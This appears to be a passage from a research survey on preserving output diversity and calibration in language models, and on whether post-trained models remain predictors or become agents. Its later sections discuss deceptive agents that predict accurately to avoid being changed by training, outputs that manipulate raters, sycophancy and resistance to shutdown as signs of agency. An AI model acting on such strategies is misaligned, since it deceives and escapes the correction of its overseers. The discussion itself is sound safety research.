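Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine a base model and an instruction-tuned model within a single answer. Their method, BACo, selects which model generates the text at each step, and switches only between words. In the best version, the instruction-tuned model is used whenever its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model is used if its top token's probability is below a threshold, and the instruction-tuned model is used if it isn't. Raising the threshold gives more of the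 text to the base model.

The paper reports a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest earlier methods that need no training. It plots diversity against quality at many settings and measures the area under each curve. The table gives averages for Llama models on NoveltyBench.

| | All measures | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Instruction-tuned model alone | 0.200 | 0.128 |
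| Two instruction-tuned models | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Base and instruction-tuned, random switching | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Base and instruction-tuned, best rule | 0.474 | 0.452 |

Most of the gain over a single model comes from including the base model, since random switching scores almost as well as the best rule. The choice of rule matters more for variety of meaning, where random switching never gave the best trade-off on one of the stricter measures. The area is also larger for methods with a wide range of settings, so the score of 0.014 probably understates the quality of the outputs from the pair of instruction-tuned models.

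Four annotators preferred BACo to the instruction-tuned model for diversity on 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of WildChat prompts. They also rated its quality higher on NoveltyBench, giving it 4.04 out of 5 and the instruction-tuned model 2.83. But Wang and colleagues compared the methods at settings with nearly equal automatic quality scores, so the instruction-tuned model may not have been at its best. BACo tended to end its answers too early when the threshold was set to strongly favour diversity.

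The switching rule is poorly suited to calibrated prediction. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model has to answer the survey question on religion in one word. With no information about the respondent, the base model's top answer has a probability of 30%, so BACo samples from the base model and reproduces the national figures. If the prompt adds that the respondent attends a service every week, the top answer's probability rises to 74%, and BACo switches to the instruction-tuned model. If that model always answers "very", the forecast loses its calibration when the context is informative.

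BARE also works with models that BACo cannot use. BARE's refiner needs only ordinary chat access, so a user can pair an open base model with a closed assistant. BACo requires each model to continue text that the other has started, which an assistant that rejects prefilled answers cannot do.

### Base models as assistants

Prompting alone can make a base model behave much like an assistant. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave base models sample conversations and rough hints about what each reply should contain. The replies were as similar to an instruction-tuned model's as that model's replies were to one another. Because the hints supply part of the answer, this result shows that base models can write such replies, but not that they would choose the same content without hints.

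Lake and colleagues also argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training is harmless, because the assistant leaves out irrelevant text and combines in one long reply what the base model would spread over several. Someone looking for information may lose little, but one reply that covers every view cannot replace a set of respondents who each hold one. Filtering out poor text also cannot explain the whole loss. Sorensen and colleagues counted only valid outputs and still found that base models given examples produced about twice as many distinct ones as post-trained models.

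### What developers disclose

Of the models described here, only the Spectrum-tuned ones come with an explicit claim to improve all three predictor properties, and they are not general-purpose assistants. OpenAI's changelog and Anthropic's release notes cover features, prices and compatibility. They don't mention calibration, coverage or in-context steerability, but either company could train for these properties without announcing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had the best score on SimBench, whether or not Anthropic trained it to predict survey answers. Training may also include controls that users never see, like the toxicity tokens in PaLM 2's pretraining data.

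OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that post-training made its calibration much worse. Developers of current closed models could show whether the same is true of theirs by publishing calibration error, distributional alignment and k-shot loss before and after post-training.

### One model or two

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for chat and for fitting distributions. Spectrum-tuned models are much worse at chat than instruction-tuned models, but this may only be because they were not trained for it. Merged models are better evidence of a conflict between the two goals. They usually became better calibrated but worse at following instructions, although changes in prompt format may have exaggerated the trade-off.

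Other results suggest that the conflict is not fundamental. Llama's instruction tuning improved calibration on four of five held-out tasks, and DARLING raised both variety and win rates. Sorensen and colleagues found that brief Spectrum Tuning gave the same average distributional alignment whether it started from instruction-tuned or base weights.

A chat user wants a good answer, while someone simulating a survey wants a typical respondent's answer, and the prompt format can indicate which. A single model could in principle learn both, if training in one format did not narrow its outputs in the other. Such spillover is a risk, because Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training also changed answers on topics it had never covered. A direct test would be to train one model on both formats and compare it with two specialised models of the same size.

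## Whether a model that keeps its distribution is still a predictor

Coverage, calibration and steerability describe a model's outputs, but the safety case for predictors depends on how the model produces them. Two models can have the same output distribution even if one only predicts text and the other is an agent, a system that chooses its outputs to bring about some result. The agent might predict accurately only because accuracy served that result during training.

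### Why prediction might be an easier goal to instil

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a predictor from a deceptive agent by what each one tracks. A predictor tracks the process that collected its training data, which they call its camera, and outputs whatever that process would most likely record next. A deceptive agent tracks its own objective. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, its "camera" counts paperclips, and it produces the outputs that raise the count. During training, predicting accurately could be the best way to raise the count, because it keeps training from replacing the agent.

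The argument that pretraining will favour the predictor is that prediction is a simple goal to specify. Any model that predicts text well needs a detailed model of the world. Once it has one, predicting the next observation takes little more to specify, whereas satisfying human preferences also requires a rule for which facts about the world count as preferences. An agent with a simple goal of its own can work out what its trainers want as it goes along, so it may be a simpler network than one with a complicated intended goal built in. Most of that advantage disappears when the intended goal is prediction.

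Hubinger and colleagues admit some gaps in this argument. A predictor also needs a rule for what its camera would record in situations unlike any in training, and that rule could be complicated. Predicting people also requires some machinery for long-term planning, which later training could repurpose.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The simplicity argument covers only pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues call the idea that RLHF produces a predictive model of the pretrained distribution under some condition, rather than something like an agent, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". If the hypothesis is true, a model trained to be helpful predicts text under a condition such as "a helpful expert wrote this", and developers can make it safer by choosing a better condition. If the model is an agent, developers have no reason to expect that changing the condition would change its objective.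 Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

A model that keeps its distribution could still stop being a predictor in two ways, depending on how much the starting point of training matters. If it matters a lot, training could reuse the base model's planning machinery to choose outputs directly and discard most of what the model needs for general prediction, since helpful replies are a narrow kind of text. If it matters little, training tends towards the simplest network that earns a high reward. A prompt supplies a condition without making the network more complex, but RLHF has to store the condition in the weights, so an agent with a short goal could be simpler than a predictor with a long condition.

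Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, or adding a KL penalty, should help in the first case because the network has to remain capable of general prediction. These measures should help less in the second case, where it hardly matters that training began with a predictor.

### What each method implies about the condition

In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues assess fine-tuning methods by how closely they resemble pretraining and how clear a condition they impose. They expect supervised fine-tuning to be basically fine when the new data resembles pretraining data. They are more doubtful about training a model on its own outputs, which could teach it to imitate AI systems. They are also more doubtful about selecting data for something other than how well it represents the world. They regard fine-tuning on high-reward samples as essentially reinforcement learning.

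The methods in earlier sections rank differently by this standard than they do on the benchmarks. Spectrum Tuning does fairly well because much of its data consists of real people's answers. DPH-RL does worse, although it preserved pass@k, because its rehearsal set contains only model-written answers that passed a check. Control tokens in pretraining probably come closest to meeting the standard, since they leave the underlying text unchanged.

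A KL penalty supports the hypothesis in theory, because the exact optimum is a Bayesian update of the reference model, but the proof doesn't cover early stopping. Hubinger and colleagues think early stopping works much the same in practice, and cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. That paper found that an explicit penalty gave a higher training reward at a given divergence, but no higher true reward, which the training reward was meant to approximate. They point out that this is evidence about reward, while the hypothesis concerns how a model generalises.

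Some rewards correspond to an obvious condition. For example, a reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise amounts to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. The condition is less clear when the reward is for beauty, which could correspond to a more beautiful world, to one rater's taste, or to a person in the predicted world who wants the rater's approval. To make the condition clearer, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward, since the Bayesian reading requires a log-probability.

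Where this is impossible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update. A reward between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most about 2.7 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.001$ the limit is about $10^{434}$, which is too large to constrain the update in practice.

Score conditioning lets a user request a level of reward that the data supports. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best. Suppose one in a million of a model's responses earns a high score by manipulating the rater. Sampling from the top 1% raises that share to at most one in 10,000, whereas maximising reward could raise it to 100%. But a user can also request a score far above any in the data, so Hubinger and colleagues consider score-conditioned models, if used carelessly,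 more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Whether conditioning differs in kind from RLHF

Some supporters of conditioning make the stronger claim that it leaves the model a predictor while RLHF turns it into something else. Next-token training on scored text rewards a model for fitting all the text at each score, including its variety, whereas RLHF rewards it for steering text towards high scores and so discourages variation that lowers the score. If a conditioned model's outputs drifted towards some goal, its predictions would get worse and the loss would correct them. In RLHF, only the KL penalty corrects such drift, and it is often weak.

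Conditioning on a score has drawbacks too. Predicting text at every score is harder than producing only good text, so the model often performs worse. Requesting a high score still selects for responses that exploit the raters' mistakes, and this problem gets worse as the requested score rises. Variety may also matter less for a system that acts in the world than for one that drafts text.

The difference is also probably one of degree. In both cases developers know the training loss but not what the network computes. A conditioned model can also produce text selected for its effects, if it is conditioned on the text having achieved some result. It is unclear why predicting people who write demonstrations for a laboratory should be less safe than predicting the web, where some authors are manipulative.

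One thought experiment from online discussions describes two models with the same distribution but different internals. Developers train the first model to score as truthful on a probe, a tool that reads a network's internal activity. They then train the second to copy the first one's outputs perfectly. The first model would probably score as more truthful, because training shaped its internals to do well on the probe, but no test of outputs could tell the two apart. This supports the view that the training method matters, and it means that preserving a distribution is not enough to make a model safe.

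### Evidence from current assistants

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training acts largely like conditioning. In their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training narrows down which one the assistant is. Each training example is evidence for characters who would reply that way. Writing insecure code suggests malice if nobody requested it but not if someone did, which would explain why inoculation prompting works. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

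Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from inside the networks. A trait such as sycophancy involves the same patterns of internal activity whether a prompt or fine-tuning brought it out. This is better evidence than similar behaviour alone, because it suggests that prompts and fine-tuning work partly through the same mechanism. They warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They also attribute some odd failures, such as a Claude model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, to poor simulation of the assistant. That explanation may be right, but it makes their account hard to refute by observing behaviour.

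Their account could be correct even for a model that has lost the predictor properties. Suppose post-training leaves the model predicting a single character who always answers "very" to the survey question on religion. Faithful predictions of this character would be "very" 100% of the time, so a survey test would show a complete collapse even though the model is still predicting.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character accounts for all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour. The possibilities range from a network that is itself an agent, playing the assistant for its own ends, to a neutral simulator in which any goals belong to the character. In a shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is unsure whether post-training adds goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether heavier post-training will make the account less accurate. A comment on the LessWrong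 version of *The persona selection model* points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computation than pretraining and distorts the existing character. The scenario is a forecast rather than evidence, but developers now devote much of their effort to this kind of training.

### One reward, several conditions

Even if RLHF always produced a conditioned predictor, developers might not know what it was conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained to be helpful. The condition could be that the author is a very helpful AI, that the author is an AI pretending to be helpful, or only that the text is helpful. If all of these predict the same replies in training, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, so odds of 99 to 1 for a sincere author over a pretender would still be 99 to 1 after a million examples.

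More data of the same kind therefore doesn't solve the problem. Developers need examples for which the candidate conditions predict different behavior, such as situations where a pretender would expect to get away with something. Inoculation prompting partly answers the objection by showing that a few words of context can change which character an example supports, but it works only for alternatives the developer has thought of. Control tokens have the same weakness, since a token for "good" text also fits an author who only appears good.

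### When an accurate prediction is dangerous

A faithful predictor will produce harmful text when that is the likely continuation, and it may correctly infer that an AI system wrote the text it is continuing. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely the work of exceptional human players, but one in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, an AI will more often be the likely author when a prompt asks for excellent work.

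Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that people will publish a full solution to AI alignment this year, a one-in-10,000 chance that a malign superintelligence exists, and a 10% chance that such a system would publish a convincing fake. Given a document that appears to contain a solution, a malign author is then ten times as likely as a human one, so a calibrated model that responds properly to context should assign about 91% probability to the malign author. A less steerable model might continue to predict a human, so improving the predictor properties could make this danger worse.

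Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the model more likely to predict a human author by training it on text labeled with its true date and web address, or only on text from a time when AI systems were less common. If the training loss includes these labels, as it does not for MeCo's web addresses, developers could also have the model predict a text's source to see whether it infers an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues accept that careful conditioning cannot safely elicit abilities beyond those of any conceivable group of humans.

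### Whether mode collapse could make a model safer

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that mode collapse might be desirable. Because pretraining minimises forward KL to human text, putting 5% of the probability on text no human would write raises an otherwise perfect model's loss by only about 0.05 nats. That 5% could be a serious problem if the plan is to predict safe human authors. RLHF reduces that share if human approval is a good measure of whether a person would have written the text.

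The benefit comes from removing implausible text, though, and collapse also removes plausible answers. A model that always answers "very" no longer produces gibberish, but it also no longer predicts three other groups of respondents. Developers can probably remove the implausible text without losing the plausible answers, since Spectrum Tuning raised both the share of valid outputs and the number of distinct ones when the prompt had only a description.

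Hubinger and colleagues also think collapse may be a sign that RLHF models differ from true conditional predictors in other ways. The evidence is strongest when a model drops answers that earn the same reward as the ones it keeps, because a weak KL penalty alone cannot explain why it drops them.

### What tests of outputs can settle

Poor coverage, calibration or steerability shows that a model is an unreliable predictor of the people or sources in the test, but not that it has become an agent, since it may be predicting one narrow character. Good results don't rule out an agent, because an agent that benefited from looking like a predictor would also give accurate forecasts.

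Hubinger and colleagues propose two tests of the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which existing experiments have partly carried out. The first is how easily further training recovers the pretrained distribution, since easy recovery would suggest that RLHF had left most of it intact. A short run of Spectrum Tuning recovered the distributional alignment of instruction-tuned models. The second is whether some prompt can make a base model do whatever an RLHF model does. Lake and colleagues came close to showing this for chat replies, although the hints they gave the base model supplied part of the content. Both results favour the hypothesis for fairly small open models. They are weaker evidence that a model is not an agent, since an agent might also keep the ability to predict because it is useful.

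A third test looks for signs of agency, such as resistance to shutdown or a desire for money. A model that is predicting people should show these signs too, so Hubinger and colleagues recommend comparing its answers with those of real people. Resisting shutdown much more often than people do would be some evidence that the model was not just predicting a person. The researchers stress that no test of behaviour can rule out deception.

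The proposal by Hubinger and colleagues depends most on a model's predictions about conditions that no one has observed. Researchers can check only whether the predicted events unfold plausibly, which would catch crude errors but probably not a careful deception. Hubinger and colleagues therefore look to interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to verify that a model is a predictor.
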